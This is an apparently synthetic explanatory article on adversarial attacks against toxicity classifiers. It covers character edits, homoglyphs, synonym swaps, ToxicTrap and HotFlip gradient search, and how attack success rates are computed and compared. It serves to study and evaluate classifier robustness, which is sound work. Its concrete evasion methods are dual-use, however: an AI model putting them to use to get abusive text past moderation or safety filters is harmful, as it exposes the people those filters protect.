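# Search-based word and character attacks on toxicity classifiers, and what their success rates mean

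## Toxicity classifiers and how their evasion is measured

A toxicity classifier, or detector, is a model that scores how abusive, hateful or insulting a text is. News sites, forums and games use these classifiers to check more comments than their moderators could read, and AI developers use them to filter training data and grade their models' output. Anyone who wants to get an insult past a classifier has a reason to alter it until the score drops. Researchers imitate this with search-based attacks, programs that start from a toxic comment and try small changes to its spelling or wording, stopping if the classifier lets a version pass. Researchers usually report an attack success rate (ASR), the share of attacked comments for which the program found a passing version. This rate depends heavily on which comments they attacked, which changes they allowed and what score they counted as toxic.

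### From score to verdict

Most classifiers score text on a scale from 0 to 1, and the website that runs the classifier chooses a threshold above which it treats a text as toxic. Suppose a classifier gives "you are an idiot" 0.92 and "you are an artist" 0.04. A site with a threshold of 0.7 blocks the first comment and publishes the second. If somebody then writes "you are an idiiot" and it scores 0.65, the misspelling evades the filter on this site but would fail on a site that runs the same classifier with a threshold of 0.5.

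In *Shielding Google's language toxicity model against adversarial attacks*, Rodriguez and Rojas-Galeano (2018) made 1,000 scrambled variants of each of 24 toxic comments, using lookalike symbols, stray punctuation and repeated letters. They scored the variants with Perspective, a free service from Google's Jigsaw unit. Under the milder scrambling, the average score fell below 0.5 for 18 of the 24 comments. With a cut-off of 0.75, all but one would have counted as harmless.

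A site can also set more than one threshold. The Perspective plugin for Discourse, a forum program, let administrators choose one score for warning writers before they posted and another for flagging posts to a moderator. An altered comment might score below the flagging threshold but not the warning threshold, so a tester has to say which action the attack was meant to avoid.

Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) argue in *Bye Bye Perspective API* that Perspective scores don't measure how severe a comment is or how many readers would find it toxic. Jigsaw normalised the scores against a dataset that was half toxic and half not, so they reflect the model's confidence under an even split that no real comment section has. This contradicts the common reading, given in *Polarized Patterns of Language Toxicity and Sentiment of Debunking Posts* (2025), that a score of 0.7 means 7 in 10 people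 would find the comment toxic. If Hartmann and colleagues are right, a fall from 0.9 to 0.45 does not mean a comment is half as toxic, and an average drop in score is a poor substitute for counting changed verdicts. They add that researchers mostly picked thresholds ad hoc, such as 0.7, and often did not report them.

Many classifiers return several scores. A multilabel classifier scores each kind of abuse separately, so one comment can be both an insult and a threat, while a multiclass classifier chooses exactly one class. The tester needs a rule for turning the output into "toxic" or "benign". *All You Need is "Leet"* (Kahu and Ahuja, 2025) used HateSonar, an open library with the classes hate speech, offensive language and neither, and treated a text as toxic unless "neither" had the highest score.

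### The classifiers in use

Three kinds of classifier matter for testing. One is the fine-tuned encoder, a neural network such as BERT that developers train on large amounts of general text and then on labelled comments. According to Hartmann and colleagues, Detoxify is the most used open one. Its makers trained it on data from three public Jigsaw competitions, and they warn in the documentation that it scores profanity as toxic whatever the writer's tone. Because anyone can download the weights, a tester can attack a fixed version as often as needed, and others can repeat the test.

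Commercial services keep the model on the provider's machines. Perspective has been the standard one since 2017, and at its peak it handled 500 million requests a day. It scored only the first 501 characters of a text, a limit missing from its published documentation, so a tester who altered the end of a long comment may have changed text that never reached the model. Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* gives 31 December 2026 as the end of the service. OpenAI's moderation endpoint, also free, sorts text into thirteen fixed categories. The model behind its "latest" label can change from one month to the next.

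Language models such as Llama Guard and ShieldGemma can also classify toxicity. The operator defines forbidden content in the prompt, and the model judges each comment against that definition. This lets a site apply its own rules, but a test result then applies only to a specific combination of model and prompt. Hartmann and colleagues find that people track prompt versions no more carefully than they tracked model versions.

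### The comments that testers attack

Most published tests draw their toxic comments from two families of data. One comes from Wikipedia's discussion pages, with each comment judged by ten crowd workers. *All You Need is "Love"* (Gröndahl, Pajola and colleagues, 2018) reports 13,590 personal attacks and 102,274 ordinary comments in the version it used. The other consists of larger sets that Jigsaw later published for public competitions, with separate labels for categories such as insults, threats and obscenity.

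"Jigsaw data" can therefore refer to more than one dataset. Bespalov, Bhabesh and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Building a Robust Toxicity Predictor*, describe their Jigsaw set as Wikipedia comments, but it has about 1.85 million texts and a label for sexually explicit content. That sounds more like the data from the competition on Jigsaw's *Research* page that used about two million comments from the Civil Comments platform. Anyone trying to reproduce their numbers would need to know which dataset they used.

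The other family comes from Thomas Davidson and colleagues, who searched Twitter in 2017 for phrases from a hate-speech lexicon and had crowd workers label the tweets. Gröndahl and colleagues report 1,430 tweets labelled as hate speech, 19,190 as offensive but not hateful, and 4,163 as neither. The tweets average about 20 words and the Wikipedia comments 84, so changing one word alters a much larger share of a tweet.

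The share of toxic examples differs even more. In the test portions that Bespalov and colleagues used, just under 5% of the Jigsaw comments were toxic, against roughly 80% of the tweets. The datasets also define abuse differently. A model that Gröndahl and colleagues trained on Wikipedia attacks reached an F1 score (a measure of classification quality with a best value of 1) of 0.86 on data of the same kind, but 0.37 on the Davidson tweets when only hate speech counted as the positive class. These differences make an attack success rate from one dataset weak evidence about the other.

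### An attack in four parts

*TextAttack* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020) divides every text attack into four components, and most later work uses this scheme. The goal function defines what counts as success. The transformation is the set of permitted edits, such as doubling a letter or replacing a word with a synonym. Constraints exclude edited texts that differ too much from the original, for example by capping the number of changed words. The search method determines which permitted edit to try next.

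In symbols, let $F$ be the classifier, $x$ the seed comment (the original toxic text), and $b$ the benign verdict. The attack looks for a text $x'$, reachable from $x$ by permitted edits, such that

$$F(x') = b, \quad F(x) \neq b, \quad C_i(x, x') \text{ holds for every constraint } C_i.$$

A text that meets these conditions should be an adversarial example, meaning one that the classifier gets wrong although a person would still judge it as they judged the original. The formula uses the constraints as a substitute for human judgment, and how well they approximate it is a separate question.

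Trying every version of a comment is impractical without constraints. A 20-word comment with 20 possible synonyms for each word has $21^{20}$ versions, more than $10^{26}$. If the tester allows at most two changed words, about 76,000 remain. That is still a lot to send to a service that limits requests, so testers use more efficient search methods.

Most of the 16 published attacks that Morris and colleagues catalogue are untargeted, meaning that any wrong label counts as success. Against a classifier with the classes "hate", "offensive" and "neither", an untargeted attack succeeds when it moves a comment from "hate" to "offensive", although the site would presumably block the comment either way. Bespalov and colleagues wrote the ToxicTrap attack to fix this. Against a classifier that gives each text one verdict, ToxicTrap succeeds only if the classifier labels as benign a comment it had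 previously flagged as toxic.

For a multilabel classifier the condition is stricter, because removing the insult is no use if the comment still counts as obscene. ToxicTrap requires the benign label to switch on and every toxic label to switch off in the same altered text:

$$F_b(x) = 0, \quad F_b(x') = 1, \quad F_t(x') = 0 \text{ for every toxic label } t.$$

The program guides its search by the sum of the benign score and one minus each toxic score. Suppose a toy classifier scores a comment 0.05 for benign, 0.90 for insult and 0.70 for obscene. The sum is 0.05 + 0.10 + 0.30 = 0.45. An edit that changes the scores to 0.55, 0.05 and 0.55 raises the sum to 1.95, but the attack fails because the obscene score is still above the threshold of 0.5. Another edit, giving 0.60, 0.40 and 0.45, would succeed with a sum of only 1.75. In the published pseudocode, the program checks for success only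 when the sum has improved, so a search that found the first edit first would discard the second. The ASR can therefore be slightly low for reasons unrelated to the classifier's robustness.

The attacker's access to the classifier limits which searches are possible. With white-box access, the attacker can use the model's parameters to compute gradients, which show how the score would respond to small changes in the input. With score-based access, the attacker sees a numerical score for each query, or submitted text. With decision-only access, the attacker sees only whether each text was judged toxic. In a transfer attack, the attacker prepares altered texts using one model and then tries them on another.

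### What the attack success rate counts

The standard formula for success rate divides the number of successful attacks by the number attempted. Testers normally attack only the toxic comments that the classifier caught. Bespalov and colleagues do so, reasoning that there is nothing to attack in a comment that already passes.

Here are two invented classifiers, each tested on 1,000 toxic comments:

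| | Classifier A | Classifier B |
|---|---|---|
| Caught before the attack | 800 | 400 |
| Caught, then evaded by the attack | 600 | 240 |
| Attack success rate | 75% | 60% |
| False negative rate before the attack | 20% | 60% |
| Accuracy on toxic comments after the attack | 20% | 16% |
| Share of all toxic comments that now pass | 80% | 84% |

Classifier A has the worse ASR, yet it lets fewer toxic comments through than Classifier B, both before and after the attack. A's false negative rate, the share of toxic comments it misses, starts at 20% because 200 of the 1,000 comments pass unaltered. The attack gets another 600 through, which raises the rate to 80%. If $r$ is the share caught before the attack, the share that passes afterwards is $1 - r(1 - \text{ASR})$. A weak detector can have a respectable ASR simply because it already misses many toxic comments, which leaves few for the attacker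 to alter.

One of ToxicTrap's targets, a classifier trained on the Jigsaw data, caught 59.76% of toxic test comments before the attack, and a standard version of the attack got 99.27% of those past it. Out of 100 toxic comments, about 40 passed unaltered, the attack got another 59 or so through, and the classifier stopped fewer than one. A second classifier, trained on tweets, caught 96.62% before the attack, and the same attack had an attack success rate (ASR) of 72.23%. About 73 of every 100 toxic tweets therefore passed, roughly 3 that the classifier had already missed and 70 because of the attack.

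Raising the threshold removes borderline comments from the attacked set and makes it easier for altered versions of the remaining comments to score below it. The ASR can therefore rise or fall, but the share of all toxic comments that pass cannot fall if the attacker has the same altered versions to choose from.

Accuracy after attack, the other common figure, usually covers the whole test set. TextAttack's *What is an adversarial attack in NLP?* gives an example with 200 film reviews. The model misclassified 43 before any attack, and the program attacked the other 157 and succeeded on 128. The ASR was therefore 128 in 157, or 81.5%, and accuracy after attack was 29 in 200, or 14.5%. When the tester attacks every correctly classified text, the ASR equals 1 − (accuracy after attack ÷ accuracy before attack).

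For toxicity classifiers, accuracy after attack can fail to reflect how much abuse gets through. Suppose Classifier A's test had also included 1,000 harmless comments, of which it correctly classified 950, and that the tester left these unaltered because nobody disguises a harmless comment. Its accuracy after attack would be 1,150 out of 2,000, or 57.5%, even though it now lets through 80% of the abusive comments.

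The conversion is still useful for comparing attacks. Morris and colleagues ran five attacks against one small film-review classifier with 77.30% accuracy. Accuracy fell to 2.23% under TextFooler, a synonym-swapping attack, but only to 64.57% under their word-swapping version of HotFlip. These results correspond to ASRs of 97% and 16% on the same classifier. An ASR therefore describes a classifier and an attack together, and the phrase "the model's attack success rate" omits which attack was used.

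Some papers report figures that resemble an ASR but are calculated differently. Kahu and Ahuja report that their best combination of edits evades detection for 86.8% of hateful text. They divide by every tweet in the dataset, including any that Perspective had not rated toxic before the edits. They count as successes tweets that moved from "toxic" (0.66 and up) to "maybe toxic", as well as tweets so garbled that Perspective returned no score. Without the unscored tweets, the figure is 79.76%. For another combination, excluding them lowers the result from 83.6% to 49.68%. Whether an unscored comment has evaded detection depends on whether the website publishes it or holds it for a moderator.

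### The first attacks on Perspective

According to the University of Washington, Jigsaw opened a demonstration site for Perspective on 23 February 2017. The next day, four researchers at the university were testing it by hand. In *Deceiving Google's Perspective API Built for Detecting Toxic Comments*, Hosseini, Kannan and colleagues (2017) took nine rude sentences from the site and altered the offending words by adding a dot or spaces, doubling a letter or swapping two letters. They could see only the scores, and they kept trying alterations until a score fell. In 2018, Gröndahl and colleagues retested the same nine alterations on the service.

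| Altered words | Original, 2017 | Altered, 2017 | Altered, 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| idiiot | 0.84 | 0.20 | 0.94 |
| st.upid | 0.86 | 0.02 | 0.38 |
| i.diots, un.educated | 0.90 | 0.15 | 0.79 |
| idiiots, nationaalists, l.ies | 0.80 | 0.17 | 0.90 |
| st.upid, ig.norant | 0.91 | 0.11 | 0.53 |
| stuipd | 0.89 | 0.17 | 0.82 |
| id.iots | 0.90 | 0.12 | 0.70 |
| mo.ron | 0.80 | 0.13 | 0.64 |
| S c r e w | 0.79 | 0.17 | 0.78 |

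The 2017 scores cover nine successes that people picked by hand, so they show that evasion was possible but not how often attempts succeed. Hosseini and colleagues noticed that random misspellings worked less well. They also found that a successful alteration of a word tended to work in other sentences, which would let an attacker build a dictionary of such alterations.

Jigsaw had evidently updated the model by 2018. Doubled and swapped letters no longer worked, but dots still lowered the score. Again, the number of the nine alterations that had failed depends on the threshold. At 0.5, only one sentence still passes. At 0.7, three do, and a fourth scores exactly 0.7.

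The repair covered little beyond the published tricks. When Gröndahl and colleagues deleted the spaces from the same nine sentences and added the word "love", every score was below 0.40, the top of the range that Perspective then labelled unlikely to be toxic. In a paper dated 2025, Kahu and Ahuja also rechecked the 2017 alterations and reported that they now scored high. They printed no scores for these alterations, and their newest references are from 2019, so they probably ran the check years before the paper's date.

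## Deciding which character and word changes count

People hand-picked the nine alterations that fooled Perspective in 2017, and readers could still recognise every insult. A search program needs an explicit list of permitted edits. If the list is too broad, the program may turn "you are an idiot" into "you are an artist", which would get past any classifier because it is harmless.

### Changing letters

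There are only a few basic character edits. DeepWordBug, the attack introduced in *Black-box Generation of Adversarial Text Sequences to Evade Deep Learning Classifiers* (Gao, Lanchantin and colleagues, 2018), uses four. It can swap two adjacent letters ("team" becomes "taem"), substitute a letter ("texm"), delete one ("tem") or insert one ("tezam"). HotFlip, a white-box attack, inserts, deletes and replaces characters but doesn't swap them, according to the survey *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses for Social Network Text Processing Applications* (Alsmadi, Ahmad and colleagues, 2021).

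In *TextBugger*, Li, Ji and colleagues (2018) also insert a space inside the word ("f oolish") or replace a letter with a visually similar character ("fo0lish", with a zero). Their program leaves the first and last letters in place when it deletes or swaps letters, which should help readers recognise the word. They write that they split only words of fewer than six letters, because a longer word might break into two real ones. But their examples split "foolish", "awfully" and "cliches", which all have seven letters, so anyone reimplementing TextBugger has to choose between the rule and the examples.

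Homoglyphs are characters that look the same to a reader, such as the Cyrillic "а" and the Latin "a", but have different codes in Unicode, the standard that assigns a number to every character. ToxicTrap evaded a classifier by replacing a "t" in "traitors" with the monospace "t" that Unicode provides for mathematics. As *Data interference* (2025) explains, Unicode defines normalisation forms, which are standard procedures for converting equivalent characters to a common form. Some of these would turn the monospace letter back into an ordinary "t", but none would convert a Cyrillic letter to its Latin look-alike, because Unicode treats them as different characters. A site therefore needs its own conversion table for Cyrillic letters, and Kahu and Ahuja suggest building one by reversing the attacker's list of substitutions.

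A tester therefore has to know whether the site cleans the text before classifying it. *Baszta* (2026) describes a cleaning step for a Polish safety classifier that converts Greek and Cyrillic look-alikes, rejoins spaced-out words, collapses repeated letters and reverses leetspeak (digits and symbols in place of letters). On 520 prompts, leetspeak lowered the classifier's average F1 across labels from 0.496 to 0.415, and cleaning raised it to 0.471. The test was favourable to the cleaning step because the developers had made the substitutions it reversed.

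Edit lists also depend on the language. Korean writing combines letters into syllable blocks, so a writer can disguise a word by changing one part of a block, which has no equivalent in English. *Obfuscation Rules for Detecting and Detoxifying Korean Toxicity* (2025) therefore supplies a separate set of rules and a dataset. People who want to get abuse past a filter also don't restrict themselves to a published list. *Evolving Hate Speech Online* (2025) found posters using misspellings, implied hate and coded terms such as "salads", which neither a spelling edit nor a thesaurus would produce from a slur. *ContiGuard* (2026) describes a similar problem with defences, which typically train on a fixed set of alterations while people keep inventing others.

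### Why a misspelling works

A classifier first converts text into numbered units. A misspelling can change those units far more than it changes what a person reads.

Older word-level models look up each word in a dictionary and replace every word outside it with the same "unknown" entry. Gao and colleagues note that seven letters can form about 8 billion strings, while a dictionary often contains no more than 50,000 words, so a random misspelling almost always falls outside it. Such a model receives both "you are an idiiot" and "you are an idoit" as "you are an [unknown]". This explains why the choice between DeepWordBug's four edits made little difference in their tests. Swaps did somewhat worse because each one counted as two edits toward the permitted total.

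Most current classifiers split text into subwords, which are common words or fragments of a few letters. Detoxify, the BERT models that ToxicTrap attacked, and language models such as Llama Guard all do this. A subword model might keep "idiot" whole but split "idiiot" into "id", "ii" and "ot". It still receives all the letters, but in fragments that rarely appeared in insults in its training data.

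*When Is Noise Response Universal?* (Tao, Friedland and Kong, 2026) measured this effect on general-purpose models rather than abuse detectors. At the same rate of random damage, replacing characters changed the sequence of subwords 4 to 10 times as much as deleting words. Part of that gap arises because replacing 10% of characters damages about 41% of five-letter words, while deleting 10% of words damages only 10%. The rest comes from damaged words breaking into several unfamiliar pieces.

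Hate-speech classifiers show the same weakness. In *Multiclass Hate Speech Detection with RoBERTa-OTA* (2026), deleting 15% of characters at random from 3,000 tweets lowered the F1 of RoBERTa, a relative of BERT, from about 97% to 76%. Deleting characters lowered F1 more than deleting up to 30% of words. A search that concentrates on the insulting words should need far fewer edits.

Perspective's current model doesn't use a subword vocabulary. *A New Generation of Perspective API* (Lees, Sorensen and colleagues, 2022) describes a model that takes in text as bytes, the codes a computer stores. An ordinary English letter is one byte, a Cyrillic look-alike is two and a monospace "t" is four. At each position the model forms blocks of one to four bytes, gives each block size a learned weight and blends the results. An extra "i" in "idiot" changes this representation but can't turn the word into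 an unknown entry. Lees and colleagues report that the model did better than strong subword models on disguised but readable comments. On ordinary English comments it did slightly worse than a BERT model with a custom vocabulary, 0.977 against 0.982.

Perspective's byte-based model doesn't split text at spaces, which conflicts with Kahu and Ahuja's guess that underscores fooled Perspective because it did. They may have tested an older version, which would fit the age of their references.

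Character-level models can still fail. Gao and colleagues attacked a word-level and a character-level network on eight datasets of news, reviews, spam and similar text, allowing 30 edits per text. Under the word-ranking method most effective against each, the word-level network lost 68% of its original accuracy and the character-level network lost 49%. The limit was very loose for the word-level network, because a single edit can make a whole word unrecognizable to it. Items in one news dataset averaged about 41 words, so 30 edits could misspell nearly three-quarters of the words in an average item.

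### Replacing words

The attacker can also replace the insult with another correctly spelled word, which a normalisation step or spellchecker cannot undo. The program then needs a source of synonyms. ToxicTrap was tested with three: WordNet, word vectors and a masked language model.

WordNet is a database that groups English words by meaning, but many words have several meanings, and a program may choose the wrong one. In one tweet that Bespalov and colleagues print, WordNet's replacement for a homophobic slur was "fatigue", a synonym for an unrelated sense of the word.

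Word vectors represent each word as a list of numbers, so that a program can measure how close two words are. Most are learned from which words occur near each other in large amounts of text. This places opposites close together, because they appear among the same words, as in "the hotel was expensive" and "the hotel was cheap". *Counter-fitting Word Vectors to Linguistic Constraints* (Mrkšić, Ó Séaghdha and colleagues, 2016) shows that in GloVe, a widely used set of vectors, the five nearest neighbours of "expensive" include "cheaper" and "inexpensive".

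TextBugger is vulnerable to this problem. Li and colleagues noticed that another set of vectors placed "better" next to "worst", so they used the five nearest neighbours from GloVe instead. They said these were guaranteed to be similar in meaning, but the "expensive" example contradicts that.

Counter-fitting adjusts existing vectors with lists of known synonyms and antonyms. Let $d(v_u, v_w)$ be the distance between the vectors of words $u$ and $w$, defined as one minus their cosine similarity (1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles). With the settings that Mrkšić and colleagues used, the procedure looks for new vectors $v'$ that minimise the sum of three costs:

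$$\sum_{\text{antonyms}} \max(0,\, 1 - d(v'_u, v'_w)) \;+\; \sum_{\text{synonyms}} d(v'_u, v'_w) \;+\; \sum_{\text{neighbours}} \max(0,\, d(v'_u, v'_w) - d(v_u, v_w)).$$

The first loss term pushes antonyms apart. If "cheap" and "expensive" start with a cosine similarity of 0.7, their distance is 0.3 and the pair adds 0.7 to the total loss. This contribution falls to zero once the vectors are at right angles. The second term pulls synonyms together. The third penalises any increase in distance between words that were close in the original vectors, to preserve what those vectors captured about words on neither list.

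Mrkšić and colleagues used 12,802 antonym pairs and 31,828 synonym pairs to counter-fit word vectors. After counter-fitting, the neighbours of "expensive" were "costly", "pricy", "overpriced", "pricey" and "afford". The correlation between GloVe's similarities and human ratings rose from 0.41 to 0.58, but many errors remained. With a stronger set of vectors, counter-fitting still left "groom" and "bride" too similar and "dumb" and "dense" not similar enough. The second error matters here because replacing "dumb" with "dense" would preserve an insult.

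*Is BERT Really Robust?* (Jin et al., 2019) introduced TextFooler, a synonym-swapping attack that considers up to 50 counter-fitted neighbours of each word, all with a cosine similarity above 0.7. ToxicTrap considers 5, 20 or 50. A higher limit gives the search more candidates to try, but the later ones are further from the original meaning.

A masked language model such as BERT fills in a hidden word from the words around it. For "you are an ___" it could suggest "idiot", "angel" or "artist", which all fit the grammar, so its replacements can change the meaning of a text. In the ToxicTrap results, one tweet complained about a band's bad arena tour. The counter-fitted vectors replaced a vulgar adjective in it with "lousy", WordNet gave "stinky" and the masked model gave "wild". In another tweet, "traitors" became "betrayers" with the vectors and "members" with the masked model. These examples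 were selected by Bespalov and colleagues, so they don't show how often each source gives a bad replacement.

### What the automatic limits miss

The simplest automatic limits, or constraints, count how much of a comment has changed. Edit distance counts the fewest character insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn one text into another. Here it is for four alterations of "you are an idiot", with the share of words changed:

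| Altered comment | Edit distance | Words changed | Still an insult? |
|---|---|---|---|
| you are an idiiot | 1 | 25% | yes |
| you are an idiom | 1 | 25% | no |
| you are an imbecile | 6 | 25% | yes |
| you are an artist | 4 | 25% | no |

A limit of one edit would accept "idiom" and reject "imbecile". Edit distance is a reasonable limit for misspellings, provided the program also excludes real words, but it is almost no help in judging synonyms. The share of words changed does not help in this example. TextBugger's developers also measured word overlap with the Jaccard coefficient, the number of words that two texts share divided by the number of different words in both. It is 3 ÷ 5 = 0.6 for all four.

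The amount of change measured also depends on the unit used to count edits. *Robust Detection of LLM-Generated Text under Contamination* (2026), a study of detectors for AI-written text, counted edits in subwords. Replacing letters with look-alikes changed a median of 96% of the subwords, although the text looked much the same. It also increased the number of subwords so much that 87% of the texts exceeded the detector's limit of 512, compared with 5% of unaltered texts. If an abuse classifier has a similar limit, an insult late in a long comment could fall outside it even if the insult itself is unaltered.

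ToxicTrap's recommended settings limit the share of changed words to 10%, but its successful attacks on tweets changed 18% to 24% of words on average. Rounding up to one whole word would explain this for very short tweets, but not for every published example. *TaeBench* (Zhu, Bespalov and colleagues, 2024) gives a ToxicTrap example that changed two words out of nine, turning the "incompetent idiots" running a city into "capable geeks". A tester should report the share of words actually changed as well as the limit.

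A part-of-speech check protects grammar by requiring a replacement to be the same part of speech as the original word. Without it, ToxicTrap put "bollocks" where the arena-tour tweet needed an adjective, and with it the replacement was "lousy". The check doesn't ensure that the meaning stays the same, since "idiots" and "geeks" are both plural nouns. It lowered the success rate of ToxicTrap's standard search on tweets only from 72.4% to 72.2%.

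The most ambitious limit uses a sentence encoder, a model that converts a whole sentence into a vector. The program rejects an altered comment if its vector is not similar enough to the original's. TextBugger requires a cosine similarity of at least 0.8, and ToxicTrap an angular similarity of at least 0.84. Angular similarity is usually defined as $1 - \arccos(\text{cosine})/\pi$, so ToxicTrap's limit corresponds to a cosine of about 0.88 and is stricter than it looks beside TextBugger's 0.8.

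A sentence encoder is supposed to catch changes of meaning, yet an attack that uses one produced "capable geeks". The attack removed the insult, but most of the sentence was unchanged and still about who was running Seattle, and the encoder isn't built to give insults extra weight. Jin and colleagues found that similarity fell almost linearly as the share of changed words rose ($R^2 = 0.94$ for classification tasks). They took this as a sign that both were useful measures of how much a text had changed. It also suggests that the similarity score adds little information beyond the word count. They also say the encoder is less sensitive to changes of meaning in texts under about 20 words, which would cover many tweets.

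The choice of comparison text also matters. Jin and colleagues describe TextFooler as comparing each candidate with the original, but their pseudocode compares it with the version from the previous step. Under the pseudocode's comparison, every replacement can pass while the comment gradually moves away from what its writer said.

### One attack, several success rates

Bespalov and colleagues ran ToxicTrap with each source of synonyms in turn, keeping the search method and the other limits fixed and switching off character edits. The figures are attack success rates, except for the last column:

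| Source of synonyms | Jigsaw, toxic or not | Jigsaw, several labels | Tweets | Queries per tweet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counter-fitted vectors, 5 neighbours | 86.0% | 84.3% | 33.7% | 22 |
| Counter-fitted vectors, 20 neighbours | 96.8% | 95.9% | 66.7% | 41 |
| Counter-fitted vectors, 50 neighbours | 98.4% | 97.9% | 70.0% | 81 |
| WordNet | 89.6% | 87.7% | 56.7% | 32 |
| Masked language model, 20 suggestions | 93.3% | 92.7% | 65.2% | 34 |

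On tweets, the ASR doubled when the program could choose from 20 neighbours instead of 5, with the same classifier and seed comments. The ASR had less room to rise on the Jigsaw data, because 5 neighbours were already enough for most comments. Bespalov and colleagues recommend 20, since using 50 roughly doubled the number of queries on tweets and raised the ASR by only about three percentage points. They also conclude that the vectors beat WordNet and the masked model, but this holds only with 20 or more neighbours. With 5, the vectors had the lowest ASR on all three classifiers.

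Adding character edits to the version with 20 neighbours raised the attack success rate from 96.8% to 99.3% on the first Jigsaw classifier and from 66.7% to 72.2% on tweets. Loosening a limit on the changes also raises the rate. When Jin and colleagues removed the sentence-encoder check from TextFooler, its success rate against a BERT model on short film reviews rose from about 87% to 93%, but the altered reviews were less similar to the originals.

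Some of the additional successes presumably expose real weaknesses that the narrower search couldn't find. Others may be comments that are no longer insulting, and only human readers can tell which are which. Success rates obtained under different limits can't be compared. ToxicTrap produced rates of 34% and 70% on the same tweet classifier by changing the number of neighbours, so if two teams reported those figures for their own classifiers under different limits, the gap wouldn't show that one classifier was more robust.

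## Searching with full access to the model: HotFlip and gradient methods

A program with access to the model's parameters can estimate how every single-letter replacement would affect the score at once, whereas a program that can only submit texts has to try each edit to learn its effect. *HotFlip* (Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues, 2017) showed how to do this for classifiers that read text letter by letter, and many later attacks on text build on its method.

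Developers have this white-box access to their own classifiers, and auditors have it if the developer gives them the weights. Anyone can get it for an open-weight detector such as Detoxify or Llama Guard by downloading the model. Outsiders can't compute gradients for Perspective or OpenAI's moderation endpoint. White-box tests can still help a provider whose real attackers lack this access, because the tests come closer to the worst case. Kahu and Ahuja, who only submitted texts to the classifiers they attacked, name white-box testing as future work for this reason.

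### Estimating every replacement at once

A character-level model receives each character as a one-hot vector, a list with one entry per character in the alphabet. The entry for the character present is 1 and the others are 0. If the alphabet contained only "o", "r" and "x", "o" would be (1, 0, 0) and "x" would be (0, 0, 1). Replacing "o" with "x" means adding (−1, 0, 1), where the −1 removes the "o" and the +1 inserts the "x".

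The loss $J(x, y)$ measures how badly the model's output for a text $x$ fits the correct label $y$. For a toxic comment with a toxicity score of $p$, a common choice is $J = -\ln p$, which grows as the score falls. The attacker therefore wants to raise the loss.

Let $a$ be the character now at position $i$ and $c$ a possible replacement. Let $x_i^{(c)}$ be the entry for $c$ in the one-hot vector at that position, and let $v$ be the vector that has −1 in the entry for $a$, +1 in the entry for $c$ and 0 everywhere else in the text. The gradient $\nabla_x J$ contains one partial derivative for each entry, which is the rate at which the loss changes as that entry increases. A first-order estimate assumes that these rates stay constant over the whole replacement:

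$$J(x + v, y) - J(x, y) \;\approx\; \nabla_x J(x, y) \cdot v \;=\; \frac{\partial J}{\partial x_i^{(c)}} - \frac{\partial J}{\partial x_i^{(a)}}.$$

Only two partial derivatives remain because every other entry of $v$ is zero. The program runs the model forward once to get the loss and backward once to get all the partial derivatives. It then does one subtraction for each possible character replacement, or flip, and picks the flip with the largest result. A 100-character comment with an alphabet of 96 characters has 9,500 possible flips, so checking each one exactly would take 9,500 forward passes.

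HotFlip treats an insertion as a series of flips, since every later letter in the word moves one place to the right. Putting an "x" in front of "idiot" takes six flips, including one that fills the empty place at the end. To compare such edits with single flips, the program divides the estimated change by the length of the edit's vector, $\sqrt{2N}$ for $N$ flips. An insertion at the start of "idiot" is therefore chosen over a single flip only if its estimated change is about 2.4 times as large. Deletions work the same way, with letters moving left. This scaling may partly explain why HotFlip chose single flips about 80% of the time in the original experiment.

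### Why the estimate can be wrong

Suppose an invented character-level classifier gives "you dolt" a score of 0.90, and the threshold is 0.5. The loss is $-\ln 0.90$, or about 0.105. Here are three of the possible flips:

| Flip | Partial derivative, new letter | Partial derivative, old letter | Estimated change in loss | True change in loss | New score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| dolt → dxlt | 2.9 | −0.7 | 3.6 | 0.36 | 0.63 |
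| dolt → dolr | 1.1 | −0.5 | 1.6 | 0.96 | 0.34 |
| dolt → dokt | 0.4 | −0.2 | 0.6 | 0.51 | 0.54 |

HotFlip would choose "dxlt", which has the largest estimated change. The true change is only a tenth as large, and the classifier still blocks the comment, though it would have allowed the comment with "dolr".

The error arises because a partial derivative is the slope at the current text, and the slope can change as the text moves away from that point. The estimate is accurate for a tiny move, such as to a letter that is 99% "o" and 1% "x", but no such letter exists, so the flip has to go all the way to "x". In this toy model, moving a fraction $t$ of the way along a flip with estimated change $d$ alters the loss by $dt - d^2t^2/4$. At 1% of the way to "dxlt", the estimated change is 0.0360 and the true change is 0.0357. For the complete flip, the estimate is 3.6 and the true change is 0.36.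 The estimate for "dokt" is much closer because that flip is a smaller step. Because large steps can make the estimate inaccurate, *GlitchMiner* (2024), a method for finding tokens that make language models misbehave, searches only among nearby tokens.

In *Corpus Poisoning via Approximate Greedy Gradient Descent*, Su, Nakov and Cardie (2024) measured how often the estimate ranks replacements correctly. They attacked search systems that match queries to passages by replacing whole tokens. The gradient identified the best replacement 9% of the time and came within the top ten 58% of the time. Ranking letters may be easier, since a token vocabulary has tens of thousands of entries. Still, the gradient seems much better at producing a shortlist than at choosing the best replacement.

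The original HotFlip, by Ebrahimi and colleagues, compares all positions in the text. Su and colleagues also criticise HotFlip for choosing a position at random and then looking for the best replacement there, but that describes a later adaptation. A tester who reads that an attack "uses HotFlip" should therefore check which version it was.

### Combining several flips

One flip is often not enough. After each flip the program computes a new gradient, because the old one was computed for the old text. A greedy search keeps only the best-ranked text at each step, while beam search keeps the best $b$ texts, where $b$ is the beam width, and extends each of them. With a beam width of two, the toy search would keep both "dxlt" and "dolr", and the next forward pass would show that "dolr" already gets past the classifier.

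HotFlip ranks a sequence of flips by adding up their estimated changes, each computed on the text as it stood just before that flip. If the estimate for the first flip is much too high, it can therefore keep the sequence in the beam for several steps.

With a beam width of $b$ and up to $r$ flips, beam search needs $O(br)$ forward passes and as many backward passes. Checking every flip exactly at every step would need $O(brL|V|)$ forward passes, where $L$ is the number of characters in the text and $|V|$ is the size of the alphabet. For a 100-character comment with 96 possible characters, a beam width of ten and up to five flips, beam search needs about 50 passes in each direction, while exact checking would need about 480,000 forward passes.

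### The original test on news and film reviews

Ebrahimi and colleagues tested HotFlip mainly on a character-level network that sorted AG's News items into world, sports, business and science or technology. They did not test it on toxicity data. The network combined a convolutional network, which picks up short letter patterns, with an LSTM, which reads a sequence in order. It misclassified 8.27% of unaltered test items. The search used a beam of ten and could change up to 10% of the characters. It rejected any change that produced a word already in the vocabulary, which would rule out turning "dolt" into "colt".

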